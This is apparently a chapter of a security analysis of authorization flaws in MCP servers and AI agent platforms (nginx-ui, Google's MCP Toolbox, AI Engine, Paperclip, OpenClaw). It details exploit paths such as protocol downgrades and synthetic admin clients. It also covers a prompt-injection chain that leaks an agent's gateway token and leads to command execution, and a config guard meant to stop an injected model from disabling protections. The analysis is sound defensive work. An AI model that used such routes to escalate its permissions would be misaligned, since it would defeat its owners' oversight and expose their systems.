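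The missing check on the message address contributes very little to that chain. According to a later advisory, GitHub's *Nginx-UI* (2026), nginx-ui's authentication check accepts the node secret and treats whoever presents it as the program's initial user. If the message address had also had this check, an attacker with the secret could have passed it by sending the secret again with every message. They could also have avoided MCP, since the secret gives access to nginx-ui's ordinary programming interface without a password, according to Nginx UI's *Node* documentation.

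On its own, CVE-2026-33032 mattered when somebody had a session identifier but no credential. The identifier is part of a web address, and web addresses tend to end up in logs. Suppose Dana's assistant has a session open and the intern can read the log of a proxy in front of nginx-ui. Until Dana disconnected, the intern could use the identifier to restart nginx, although the results would go to her stream. Someone whose account an administrator had just closed could also keep calling tools while their stream stayed open. The server was relying on an earlier check, much as the official Python kit did with its sessions.

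The severity score of 9.8 out of 10 therefore looks too high for this flaw alone. The score is based on an attacker who needs no privileges. Counting an ordinary login as a requirement would have lowered it to 8.8, which is still serious. The higher score is defensible for installations older than 2.3.3, where the backup flaw supplied the secret, but that flaw has its own score of 9.8. Version 2.3.3 closed the backup but left the message address open, so someone without a login needed to get a secret or an identifier from somewhere else. A backup stolen before the update would still supply the secret, unless the administrator had since changed it.

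### The repair and its test

The maintainers committed a fix on 14 March, ten days after Perkal's report according to Pluto's timeline, and released it the next day in version 2.3.4. The fix adds 27 characters to one line of the router, so requests to the second address go through the same authentication check as requests to the first.

They also added a regression test, which is meant to catch a repaired fault if it comes back. The test empties the allowlist so that only the authentication check can block a request. It then sends a request without credentials to each of the two addresses, and fails unless the server refuses both with status 403.

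Pluto is right that this test would have caught the original fault. But the maintainers typed the two addresses into it, so if someone adds a third address without adding the check or updating the test, the test will still pass. A more reliable version would take the full list of routes from the router, send each one an anonymous request, and fail if any route didn't refuse it, except for a short list of routes meant to be public. It should also have caught the open backup address.

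The repair leaves each address with its own list of checks. The maintainers could instead have put authentication inside `ServeHTTP`, where it would also cover any new address that called the same function. Or they could have attached it once to a group containing both addresses, where it would also cover any new address added to the group. Either change would have put both addresses behind a single check.

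### Which versions were affected

Administrators checking whether their version was vulnerable found conflicting answers. Pluto checked the source code and named 2.3.3 as the last vulnerable version. NIST's *CVE-2026-33032 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives 2.3.5 and states that no patch was available at publication, though NIST published it on 30 March, two weeks after the patched version came out. The data attached to the maintainers' advisory gives 1.99. OSV's *Nginx UI* (2026) still listed 2.3.4 and 2.3.5 as affected in a record modified on 28 October.

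Pluto is almost certainly correct, because its answer rests on the code, which shows the added check. The notes for the next release also support it. The summary in NewReleases' *github 0xJacky/nginx-ui v2.3.6* mentions a fix for an MCP crash but none for MCP authentication, and one would expect an authentication fix if 2.3.5 had still been vulnerable.

Of the two wrong answers, 1.99 is the more harmful. A scanner that uses it misses every vulnerable installation in the 2.x series, while one that uses 2.3.5 raises false alarms about two repaired versions. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, avoided the dispute by advising everyone to install 2.3.6. This was sensible, although in 2.3.6 any logged-in user could read the node secret from the program's settings and then act as its initial user.

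### Exposure and exploitation

Pluto searched Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet, for nginx-ui's icon and found 2,689 installations in more than 50 countries. That count includes all versions. Recorded Future's *April 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) gives a later count of 3,002, not all of them vulnerable. Neither figure includes installations on internal networks, which an attacker already inside could reach.

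The evidence that attackers used the flaw is weaker than the headlines suggest. Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists the flaw, CVE-2026-33032, among 31 vulnerabilities exploited that month. In its April report, however, the company dates the exploitation it observed to 1 April, on honeypots (decoy machines that record what attackers send them). That report's table of exploited flaws omits those known only from honeypots, and this flaw isn't in the table. VulnCheck added the flaw to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities on 13 April. Kovacs (2026), in *Exploited Vulnerability Exposes Nginx Servers to Hacking*, found no public information about the nature of the attacks.

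A honeypot can record a hostile request without showing that it would have worked on a real server. If the senders copied the advisory's example, their requests would probably have failed. Updating at once was still the right advice, because a working attack needed only one more step, which Pluto had published.

### Powers without checks

Perkal concludes that MCP endpoints added to an existing application "inherit the application's full capabilities but not necessarily its security controls". nginx-ui's MCP tools inherit its capabilities because they run in the same process as the rest of the application, with the same permission to write nginx's files. The security checks don't carry over automatically, because nginx-ui attached them to web addresses rather than to operations, so a new address has only the checks that its developer remembers to list.

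The backup address, which had nothing to do with MCP, also lacked a login check, so Perkal is too generous in describing the application's existing authentication as carefully built. The underlying weakness is that every route carries its own list of checks. MCP makes this weakness more dangerous because it puts a program's most powerful operations behind new routes all at once.

Nginx-ui has since added some checks on which operations a caller may perform. Nginx UI's *MCP Module* documentation describes a newer transport that uses `/mcp` alone. The old pair of addresses remains for older clients, under the same authentication and scopes. A token with the `mcp:read` scope allows only the reading tools, while `mcp:write` also allows those that change the server. The program rejects credentials in web addresses, because they leak through logs and browser history. It also checks an argument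 to one tool, so that a caller with only `mcp:read` cannot retrieve a configuration file containing a private key. The March repair included none of these controls. It checked only that the caller had logged in or held the node secret, and any such caller could use all 12 tools.

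## Valid tokens that opened the wrong tools

A server that has established who is calling still has to decide what the call may do, and that depends on two sets of permissions. Suppose Dana connects an agent to her company's database. She may want the agent to use only part of her authority, and the token's scopes record which part. Her role in the application determines what she may do herself, with or without an agent. A tool should run only if both allow it:

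the token's scopes cover the tool AND the user's role permits the operation

A `read` scope should therefore restrain an administrator's agent, while an `admin` scope should give the intern no new powers. In a thread that gagosha started, the developers of an MCP server for Drupal, a program for running websites, discussed what users should see when they approve a client. One of them pointed out, "We are exposing scopes, not permissions."

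In 2026, Google's database server and a popular WordPress plugin both validated tokens correctly, but the server failed to check scopes on some routes and the plugin failed to check roles.

### Google's Toolbox and the missing header

MCP Toolbox for Databases is Google's open-source server for connecting agents to databases. Its operator can give each tool a list of required scopes, in a setting called `scopesRequired`. The server supported four revisions of MCP and had a separate protocol handler for each. (A protocol handler reads a request in one revision's format and passes it to the tool, so it is really a dispatcher.)

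Only the protocol handler for the 25 November 2025 revision checked the required scopes, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-11719 Detail* (2026). The three handlers for older revisions let any authenticated client call any tool.

Suppose the intern has a token with only the `read` scope, and a tool that deletes customer records requires `admin`. The intern's client sends the same call twice:

1. The first request names the revision 2025-11-25 in its `MCP-Protocol-Version` header. The server accepts the token and selects the newest protocol handler, which finds that the token lacks `admin` and refuses the call.
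2. The second request has no version header. The server accepts the same token but falls back to the protocol handler for 2024-11-05, which runs the tool.

Naming any of the three older revisions in the header had the same effect. This is a protocol downgrade, in which a caller picks an older version because its checks are weaker. A client that hadn't been updated would have bypassed the scopes by accident. An operator who tested the scopes with a current client would have seen the call refused and reasonably concluded that the scopes worked.

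The fallback was reasonable because clients written before the header existed can't send it. But it sent every request that lacked the header to code without the check. The 2024 revision had no authorisation framework, so a developer who implemented it faithfully would have found nothing about scopes. The operator had attached the requirement to the tool, though, so it should have applied to requests in any format.

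NewReleases' *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026) lists the check, scope validation for individual tools, as a new feature on 21 May. Version 1.4.0 followed two weeks later, and NewReleases' *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.4.0* (2026) lists a fix described as "Centralize tool scopes validation". The description indicates that Google's developers moved the comparison into shared code instead of copying it into the three older protocol handlers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) links the vulnerability to both changes.

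Vulnerability databases differ on which versions were affected. GitLab lists everything before 1.4.0, while OSV's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) lists only 1.3.0. OSV's entry fits the description better, since the protocol handlers could differ only once one of them had the check. GitLab's is more useful to an operator, because earlier versions apparently didn't enforce scopes for individual tools under any protocol revision.

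The centralised check did not cover every route. The Toolbox also had an older HTTP interface for calling tools directly, without MCP, which operators could switch on with the `--enable-api` flag. Lutra Security's *Authorization Bypass in MCP Toolbox Legacy HTTP Endpoints* (2026) reports that in versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0, anyone who could reach that interface could call scope-protected tools without a token. The check evidently sat on the MCP routes rather than immediately in front of the tools. *CVE-2026-14537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10. GitLab rates the downgrade 8.1 on the same scale, which makes sense because the downgrade required a valid token.

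Version 1.3.0 had also closed a related gap in toolsets, which operators use to group tools. The release notes mention a fix to enforce a toolset's boundary when a client calls a tool. Before that, a toolset apparently limited which tools a client saw but not which ones it could call, so anyone who knew a hidden tool's name could still request it. Okta, a company that sells login services, says in *Scope-based tool loading* that its own MCP server removes tools from the list if the token lacks their scopes, and enforces the scopes again when a call arrives.

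### AI Engine and the subscriber's token

AI Engine is a WordPress plugin with more than 100,000 active installations. Its features include MCP tools that let agents edit posts, change settings and create users. WordPress gives each account a role, from subscriber, which can do very little, up to administrator. Each role has a set of named permissions called capabilities, which are unrelated to Hardy's unforgeable tickets.

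Version 3.4.9 of the AI Engine plugin, released on 12 May 2026, added an OAuth login for MCP so that applications such as Claude Desktop could connect without a shared secret (AI Engine, *Changelog*, 2026). The plugin accepted any valid OAuth token without checking that its owner was an administrator. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) reports that a subscriber could therefore use the administrators' tools to become an administrator. On a site with open registration, anyone could sign up as a subscriber and do this. Wordfence, which sells security software for WordPress, rated the flaw, CVE-2026-8719, at 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

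*MCP Tools Need Action-Level Authorization* (Crosley, 2026) separates three steps that are often lumped together as "the token is valid". The server must validate the token, work out which local user it represents, and then check whether that user has the capability the tool requires. AI Engine did only the first two. Once it had identified the subscriber, its login code could have immediately looked up the subscriber's role in WordPress, but it didn't. The tools evidently didn't look it up either, or the subscriber's calls would have failed there.

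Wordfence notified the plugin's developer, Jordy Meow, on the evening of 15 May, according to the timeline in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. The next day Meow released version 3.5.0, which requires administrator capability both when a user authorises an application and when the server validates a token. The first check stops subscribers from getting new tokens, and the second stops them from using any they had obtained during the previous four days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 18 May.

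### The same check, lost before

A year earlier, AI Engine's MCP tools had been open to subscribers for a different reason. Versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 of the plugin admitted every logged-in user by default, as Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) explains. A site's owner could configure a secret token, but the plugin checked it only if the caller sent one, and otherwise still admitted any logged-in user. Callers could therefore avoid the check by omitting the token, just as they could by omitting the Toolbox's version header. The flaw seriously affected only sites whose owners had enabled the MCP module, which was off by default.

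Version 2.8.4 changed the default in June 2025 so that only administrators could use the tools. But the patched code that Wordfence published contains a new branch for OAuth tokens, which looks up the token's owner, makes that person the current user and grants access without checking their role. The gap that Wordfence reported in May 2026 was therefore already in the fix for the earlier one.

Wordfence found that the OAuth login in 2.8.4 didn't validate the address to which it returned users, so an attacker could intercept the authorisation code. Version 2.8.5 soon took that branch out of use by disabling OAuth altogether, according to Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.4* (2025). When OAuth came back the following May, the role check was still missing. ZeroPath's *Brief Summary* (2026), an AI-generated analysis that may contain errors, quotes a line from the vulnerable 3.4.9 code that matches the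 2.8.4 code down to its comment. If the quotation is right, Meow probably revived the old code. Disabling a feature stops attacks on it, but any unnoticed flaw returns when the feature is switched back on.

A third flaw exposed the shared token. An option called "No-Auth URL" put the token in the web address of the MCP server, and the plugin let WordPress list that address in a public index of the site's programming interface. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) reported that anyone could read the token there. The option was off by default, and version 3.1.4 removed the addresses from the index in October 2025, but owners who had used it also needed to change the token. The token was valid, but the plugin treated whoever sent it as an administrator. OAuth was a sensible replacement because its tokens identify a user.

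Requiring an administrator was also too coarse. WordPress can run many sites from one installation, called Multisite, in which the administrator of one site has no authority over users elsewhere. In July 2026, version 3.6.1 fixed MCP tools that let these administrators edit users outside their authority. Their role entitled them to use the MCP server, but not to edit those users. At the end of October, Wordfence listed another flaw that let an unauthenticated attacker register an OAuth client and take over an administrator's account.

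Some of these flaws probably came to light because AI Engine is popular and Wordfence pays researchers for reports, including $2,145 for the one on the exposed token. But developers of other WordPress plugins made similar mistakes in the same summer. In Crosley's terms, the AI Copilot plugin skipped the step of identifying the user. It didn't connect its OAuth tokens to WordPress users and treated every valid token as an administrator's session, according to Lutra Security's *AI Chatbot & Workflow Automation by AIWU* (2026). Wordfence's *MountDev AI MCP Connector for WordPress* (2026) describes aFlaw in which the connector identified the wrong user, letting a stranger register a client and obtain a token bound to an administrator.

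### Paperclip's two ways to make a company

Paperclip is an open-source platform for managing groups of AI agents, which it organises into "companies". In its default authenticated mode, anyone who could reach the server could open an account without confirming an email address. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes how such a person could take over the server. The new user requested a credential for Paperclip's command-line program and approved the request themselves. This gave them "board access", a high level of control but less than an administrator of the whole installation has.

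Only an installation administrator could create a company directly, but anyone with board access could create one by importing a file. The file could define an agent and a command for it to run on the server. The new user could therefore import a company, start its agent and run any command that the Paperclip process had permission to run.

An attacker exploiting CVE-2026-41679 in Paperclip would be logged in with a valid credential by the time of the import. MITRE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) calls the attacker unauthenticated, which is fair as a warning because anyone could get an account. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Paperclip Flaw Allowed Admin Access, Code Execution*, version 2026.416.0 fixed the flaw by adding authorisation checks to both the import preview and the import itself.

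The import check ran, but it enforced a lower standard than the check on direct creation. A reviewer who only confirmed that each route had a check would have missed this. The developers could have avoided the problem by putting the stricter check in the function that creates a company, so that it applied to both routes.

### Why old versions and translated permissions lose checks

These gaps are common in compatibility code because developers add new rules where they are working, usually in the newest version. A missing rule is also hard to notice because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, nobody complains about being allowed too much. Users do notice missing information, and the Toolbox release that centralised the scope check also brought some descriptive information about tools to older revisions of the protocol.

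The caller often chooses which protocol version applies, so a server with four protocol handlers is only as strict as its least strict handler, even if few legitimate clients still use that one.

Removing old versions is the surest remedy where users can tolerate it. AI Engine dropped its older MCP transport in June 2026. Many operators can't move that fast, and new revisions keep arriving. In September, Google added the July 2026 revision to its hosted MCP servers, a separate product from the Toolbox, and kept them compatible with the previous revision, according to Google Cloud (2026). When a server supports several revisions, each protocol handler should only convert the request into a common internal form containing the caller, the tool and the arguments. The authorisation check then uses that form just before the tool runs, so a new revision doesn't need its own check.

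Crosley recommends testing low-privilege tokens against every tool that changes something or requires administrator rights. If a server supports several protocol revisions, developers should repeat the tests under each one, and again without the version header. Testing even one restricted tool this way would have exposed the Toolbox downgrade.

Translating between two permission systems loses checks for a different reason. The OAuth code can verify a token and identify its owner, and WordPress can determine what that person may do, but the plugin's developer has to write the rule that connects the two. Ordinary testing does not reveal that the rule is missing, because the tester is usually an administrator of the test site, whose calls should all succeed anyway.

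The two systems also divide permissions differently. A scope such as `admin` covers a whole class of tools, while a WordPress capability can depend on which user or post the caller wants to change. A developer who writes a table that turns scopes into roles will therefore tend to grant too much somewhere, as the Multisite flaw illustrates. Crosley's rule avoids the table by requiring an MCP tool to check the same capability that WordPress's dashboard would check for the same operation. Connecting through MCP then never adds to what a user can do, and scopes can only restrict it further.

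The rule assumes that the application has one consistent permission check for a tool to reuse. In Paperclip, a developer adding an MCP tool for creating companies could have copied the check from direct creation or the one from import, and only the direct-creation check would have been safe.

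## OpenClaw: how plugins and side routes reached tools reserved for the owner

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot and took its present name in late January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories filed against the program between 31 January and 15 April.

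OpenClaw had rules about which callers could use which tools, and the ordinary routes generally enforced them. Many of the advisories concern other routes that lacked the check. Release numbers are roughly dates, so version 2026.3.7 is from early March 2026.

### The gateway, its scopes and the owner's tools

The gateway is OpenClaw's central server. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* documentation describes it as the single control plane, to which other programs connect and declare a role and scopes. The operator role is for programs people use to control the agent, such as the command line and the web interface. The node role is for devices on which the gateway can run commands.

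OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists about ten scopes, three of which come up again and again in the advisories:

- `operator.write` lets a client send messages, invoke tools and relay ordinary commands to nodes.
- `operator.approvals` lets it answer an agent's request for permission to run a command.
- `operator.admin` lets it change the configuration and install updates, and includes every other scope.

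OpenClaw also reserves a few tools for the owner, including `gateway`, `cron` and `whatsapp_login`. The `gateway` tool reads the configuration and starts updates, and `cron` creates scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains that `gateway` is owner-only partly because the configuration can expose secrets.

OpenClaw's trust model is fairly relaxed. According to its *Security trust model*, one gateway should serve one person or a team whose members trust each other, and people who don't trust each other should run separate gateways. The maintainers describe scopes as guardrails within such a team. Plugins run in the gateway's process, and the maintainers count them as trusted code.

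The trust model affects how much each flaw matters. If Dana is the only person with a credential for her gateway, a flaw that turns `operator.write` into `operator.admin` gives her nothing she didn't already have. That flaw matters once she gives a limited token to the intern or to a script. A flaw that lets strangers in matters to everyone who runs the affected feature.

### Plugin routes with an administrator's authority

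The worst of the plugin flaws, CVE-2026-32916, let in outsiders who had not authenticated. It arose from a feature that lets a plugin add its own web addresses to the gateway, often to receive webhooks, which are messages that an outside service sends when something happens. The outside service has no gateway token, but it may sign its messages in a way that the plugin can verify. OpenClaw therefore lets a plugin mark an address `auth: "plugin"`, which tells the gateway to skip its own authentication and rely on the plugin's.

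Version 2026.3.7 had a new set of functions with which a plugin could start and manage subagents, meaning further agents that work on its behalf. Those functions relied on gateway methods, and gateway methods expect an operator with scopes. The developers supplied one in code. GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a synthetic operator client that always carried broad administrative scopes, whoever had sent the original request. The path of a hostile request looked like this:

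1. A stranger sends a request to an address that belongs to a plugin.
2. The gateway sees `auth: "plugin"` and lets the request through without authenticating it.
3. The plugin's code handles the request and calls one of the subagent functions.
4. That function calls the gateway through the synthetic client.
5. The gateway checks the client's scopes, finds administrative ones, and carries out the operation.

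The gateway checked scopes in step 5, and the result was correct for the client making the request. But OpenClaw's own code had created that client, which carried no information about the stranger from step 1. This is another confused deputy problem. Through that client, the stranger could delete sessions, read their data, or start an agent.

The advisory's severity vector gives a score of 9.4 out of 10. A gateway's exposure must have depended on its plugins, since an attacker needed one whose address led to the subagent functions. A plugin that verified signatures first would presumably have rejected a stranger's request, though a genuine webhook would still have run with an administrator's authority. According to GCVE's *Authorization Bypass in Plugin Subagent Routes via Synthetic Admin Scopes* (2026), CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 31 March. It judged that attackers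 could not easily automate an attack, and rated the technical impact as total.

Version 2026.3.11 fixed the flaw by keeping the caller's real authorisation on subagent calls, so the vulnerable code was current for only about four days. But the fix left a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-35669, in place. Plugins can also mark an address `auth: "gateway"`, so that the gateway authenticates the caller before the plugin's code runs. OSV's *Gateway Plugin HTTP Auth Grants Unrestricted operator.admin Runtime Scope to All Callers* (2026) reports that, up to version 2026.3.24, the gateway then gave the plugin's code `operator.admin` whatever scopes the caller held. An intern with a limited token could have sent a request to such an address and had the plugin act as an administrator.

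OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.25. *Gateway Plugin HTTP auth*, from the security company Mondoo, describes a change that keeps the plugin's scopes to the minimum and preserves the limits on the caller. Under the current rules, a request to one of these addresses that names no scopes starts with `operator.write`, and any role the administrator has assigned to the caller can narrow that access further. The default is still generous, but plugins no longer get administrator access by accident.

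An older flaw, CVE-2026-28473, involved a command typed into a chat. An owner can require approval before an agent runs a shell command. A client that answers such a request directly needs `operator.approvals`. Typing `/approve` in the chat reached the same gateway method through an internal client with high privileges, so anyone with `operator.write` could do it, according to NVD (2026). The intern could ask the agent to run a command and then approve the command as well. Versions before 2026.2.2 were affected. (VulnCheck, which submitted the record, first scored the flaw as if an attacker needed no account, and corrected that the next day.)

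Developers keep writing internal clients like these because an identity with every permission always works, whereas a narrower one fails in testing until they work out which permissions the call needs. A webhook has no operator behind it, so the code has to supply some identity before the gateway will accept the call. It is safer to pass the original caller's permissions along with every internal call, and to give a webhook its own identity with very few permissions.

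### Asking the agent to do it

An agent gives its users a second way to reach a tool. The gateway may block the intern's direct call to `cron`, but the intern can also ask the agent to schedule the job. If the software then checks only the agent's authority, the intern can get the job scheduled despite the block.

OpenClaw's developers saw part of this problem early. Up to version 2026.2.17, the code recognised owner-only tools by comparing names in several separate places, and some internal calls carried broad default scopes. OSV's *OpenClaw's owner-only gateway tool access checks were incomplete* (2026) describes the repair in version 2026.2.19. The developers marked the three tools themselves as owner-only, moved the check into shared code that wraps the tools, and deleted the duplicate checks. They also listed the scope each gateway method requires in one table, and wrote tests to check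 that every exposed core method had an entry.

This was the right kind of repair, but it didn't cover agent runs. Up to version 2026.2.26, a caller with `operator.write` could use the owner-only tools `gateway` and `cron` through an agent, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-32051, affected gateways whose owners had issued tokens with limited scopes. Version 2026.3.1 enforced the owner-only rule consistently during agent runs and tightened the classification of tools by scope. Access to `cron` was probably more serious than access to `gateway`, because a job that the intern scheduled would keep running after the chat ended, and perhaps after Dana had revoked the intern's token.

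Chat messages caused a similar problem because sending one requires only `operator.write`, but some messages are commands. GitLab explains that in version 2026.3.23, the `/allowlist` command could change the configuration and the pairing records without requiring `operator.admin`, although comparable commands did require it. OSV's *Insufficient Access Control in Gateway Agent Session Reset* (2026) describes how, before that version, a caller with `operator.write` could also reset an administrator's session by sending `/reset` or `/new` with the session's key. OSV's *Gateway operator.write Can Reach Admin-Class Telegram Config and Cron Persistence via send* (2026), from April, reports that a caller with `operator.write` could also use `send` to reach admin-level Telegram configuration and cron persistence.

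A related flaw depended on where the reply would go. A session can inherit a delivery route to an outside service, such as a Telegram chat. If a client with limited scopes sent a command into such a session, OpenClaw could treat the command as coming from the outside service, even though it still carried the client's scopes. The security company Miggo reports that commands requiring `operator.approvals` or `operator.admin` could then run with only `operator.write`. OpenClaw apparently applied its stricter rule only to messages it classed as internal.

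The gateway now works out the required scope for many calls from their content before running them. The method that starts an agent's turn needs `operator.write` for an ordinary message and `operator.admin` for `/new` or `/reset`. Changing the configuration with `/config set` needs `operator.admin` as well as the scope for sending the message. OpenClaw calls the scope attached to a method "only the first gate", because some handlers apply stricter checks to what the caller wants to change. A check on the method's name alone can't distinguish a greeting from a configuration change, since both arrive as text in the same argument.

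### The MCP server inside the gateway

OpenClaw also offers its tools over MCP to programs on the same machine, including command-line agents that it starts itself. These programs connect through a loopback address, which a computer uses to reach itself. They may be working for someone other than the owner, even though a developer might reasonably think of their traffic as internal.

Before version 2026.4.24, a caller who wasn't the owner could use the loopback to skip the owner-only policy. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) adds that the caller also skipped the hooks that run before each tool call, so any extra check an operator had put in a hook would not have run either. This vulnerability is GHSA-rj6p-xmxr-qj4h, later numbered CVE-2026-53818. Calls on this path evidently did not go through the shared check that the developers had built in February.

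Three more advisories on the loopback followed in the next few releases:

- The bundled MCP server had a list of commands that callers were not supposed to run, but one way of starting a new session missed the list. The security company Corgea gives 2026.5.12 as the first stable version with a repair.
- An outside program with a hook token can start an agent run automatically. If that run used one of the bundled command-line agents, the agent could receive the owner's authority over MCP tools, according to Corgea's *OpenClaw*. OffSeq's *OpenClaw* lists the fix in version 2026.5.20.
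- From version 2026.5.20 until 2026.6.6, callers with lower trust could again run owner-only tools through the loopback. NVD's *CVE-2026-62195* notes that they could also make actions persist beyond their permissions.

The release that fixed the hook problem is also the first affected by the last of these problems. The fix may have introduced the new problem, but the dates alone don't prove it.

According to GitLab's entry for the April flaw, OpenClaw's trusted-operator model is unchanged. Authenticated operators and installed plugins remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as an approval rule or a sandbox. The maintainers are entitled to draw the line there, and doing so saves them from treating every powerful feature as a bug. But it also makes the owner-only rule one of the few boundaries inside a gateway that they promise to defend, so its repeated failure on one route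 is more serious than the medium severity score suggests.

### Tools and settings that arrived after the filter

Some software enforces a tool policy by filtering the list of tools before the agent sees it. This works only if the list is complete when the filter runs.

Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw applied the operator's policy to its core tools and only then added tools from bundled MCP servers and from language servers, which are programs that analyse source code for an editor. According to GitLab, an added tool could stay available even though the policy would have denied it. Explicit lists of forbidden tools, restrictions to the owner, and limits for sandboxed agents or subagents all failed in this way, because they had run before the tools were added.

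The advisory, GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4, has a score of only 5.2. The flaw affected only operators who had configured both a bundled source of tools and a policy that should have blocked one of those tools, and it did not let a remote stranger into the gateway. It was still an unpleasant surprise for those operators, who had taken the trouble to write a policy.

One fix is to run the filter last. A more reliable fix is to also apply the policy when a call arrives, as Okta does with scopes, so that the order in which the software assembled the list no longer matters.

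The owner-only `gateway` tool used to let an agent change OpenClaw's configuration. To stop a prompt-injected model from disabling the owner's protections, the developers maintained by hand a list of settings that the tool could not change. The list did not keep up as the configuration grew, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. According to OSV's *OpenClaw*, the list had earlier omitted the sandbox policy, the gateway's own authentication settings and the configuration of MCP servers, among other things, until version 2026.4.20 fixed the problem.

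An owner-only check doesn't help here, because the agent is working for the owner. The list was not a fail-safe default either, because it left each new setting open to the model. OpenClaw has since removed the `gateway` tool's ability to write to the configuration. An agent must now request changes through a separate tool, which turns each request into one of a set of defined operations. OpenClaw applies the permissions of the run that made the request, and a restricted run needs a person's approval.

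### Labels that the caller wrote

Users soon tire of approving every file an agent reads, so software tends to approve harmless operations automatically. It must then determine which operations are harmless.

OpenClaw can act as a client in the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects an agent to the program through which a person uses it. Up to version 2026.2.22-2, this client automatically approved calls that appeared to be read operations. It judged this partly by the call's `kind` field and partly by whether the tool's name suggested reading. A malicious tool could therefore skip the approval prompt by setting `kind` to the right value or using a suitable name. GCVE's *OpenClaw ACP client has permission auto-approval bypass via untrusted tool metadata* (2026) rates the flaw, CVE-2026-32898, as moderate. The attacker needed a malicious or compromised tool in the conversation, and the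 bypass applied to operations that the client classed as reading.

Version 2026.2.23 ignores `kind` when deciding whether to approve a call automatically, and approves it only if it comes from a core tool that OpenClaw recognises by its identifier. It also limits automatic approval to files under the current working directory. Even a genuine read by a recognised tool can be harmful if the file holds Dana's private keys.

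The developers had already dealt with automatic approval that month. Before version 2026.2.14, ACP clients could approve risky tools with too little user involvement, and an HTTP endpoint meant for a limited set of tools did not block those that create and control agent sessions. A caller who could log in to the gateway might have combined the two flaws to start an agent and have its actions approved with nobody watching, which is why GitLab scores the pair at 8.8.

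The MCP loopback had the same fault, except that the false label described the caller. Before version 2026.4.22, a program could claim in a request header to be acting for the owner, and the gateway accepted the claim. According to Corgea, the gateway now issues one token for the owner and a different one for everybody else, and uses only the token to tell them apart. A program that has only the non-owner token can't produce the owner's.

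### The 470 advisories

To find a pattern, Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted the advisories by attack surface, the part of OpenClaw where the vulnerable operation takes place, and mapped each surface to the stages of an attack. They also compared the code before and after the repair for selected flaws. The counts by surface, for an early snapshot in February and the full set in April, are as follows.

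| Attack surface | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
| Messages from outside channels | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for running shell commands | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| The model's context | 5 | 11 |
| Host system, model provider and agent-to-agent messages | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws (7 critical and 47 high-severity), which isn't surprising because every other part has to trust it.

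These numbers are less certain than they look. The study gives no procedure for placing an advisory that touches several surfaces, and it doesn't test whether two people would place it in the same row. CVE-2026-32916, for example, involves a plugin's address, the gateway's scopes and the starting of agents, so it arguably fits at least two rows. The close analysis also rests largely on the February snapshot, and covers, for example, 35 of the 119 advisories on outside channels and 7 of the 28 on plugins and skills.

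The study's main finding is that OpenClaw enforced trust separately in each layer and at each call site, with no common boundary. The best evidence comes from the code that connects OpenClaw to messaging services. An owner can list the people who may talk to the agent, but thirteen advisories record that the code compared this list with a name the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, every user has a permanent identifier and a display name. If Dana allowed `alice`, anyone who changed their display name to `alice` could give orders to Dana's agent. The code for Telegram, Discord, Matrix and several other services contained the same mistake.

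OpenClaw's Telegram code included a test confirming that the feature let in anyone whose username was on the list. The test passed because the feature was meant to work that way. When the developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed the expected result. They also wrote a migration tool that replaced usernames in existing configurations with permanent numeric IDs, because the fix would otherwise have locked out people whom owners had legitimately allowed.

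Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. This seems right, provided the function used the permanent identifier. But they go too far in their overview by attributing the channel advisories to this one cause. Of the 35 they analysed, another 10 concerned webhooks that OpenClaw failed to verify, and 12 concerned leaked credentials or injected content.

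### Three reasonable decisions in a row

The study also describes a chain of flaws that could take an attacker from one tool call to running programs on the owner's machine. Some of OpenClaw's tools sent the gateway token to whatever gateway address the call contained. An attacker who influenced such a call, for instance through prompt injection, could collect the token and use it to connect as an operator. Operators could relay commands to a node, including the one that rewrote the node's list of approved programs. The attacker could add a program to the list, and the node would then run it.

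OpenClaw's developers fixed each link in a separate change. Tools now accept only gateway addresses that the owner has configured or that belong to the local machine, and the relay no longer carries commands that alter approvals. Suwansathit and colleagues call the chain unauthenticated. The attacker does start without a credential, but needs a way to influence the agent and a network path to the gateway.

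The approval list exists to limit what people with permission to run commands on a node can run. Permission to use a tool therefore has to be separate from permission to change its rules, or people who can use the tool will soon be able to change their own limits. Each decision still made sense on its own, because somebody who may run commands on a node can seem like somebody who may manage its approvals, especially in a program designed for one owner.

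The study's main recommendation follows from this chain. Each request that crosses from one layer to the next should carry a structured record of whether an operator, an agent or another agent's session started it. A single policy should then determine whether that originator may run each command the gateway relays to a node, with the parameters given. This is very close to the check a reviewer would want before every handler runs, which covers the caller, tool and arguments. Suwansathit and colleagues did not build it, so they can't say how much work it would take to build and run, or how many of the 470 flaws it would have stopped.

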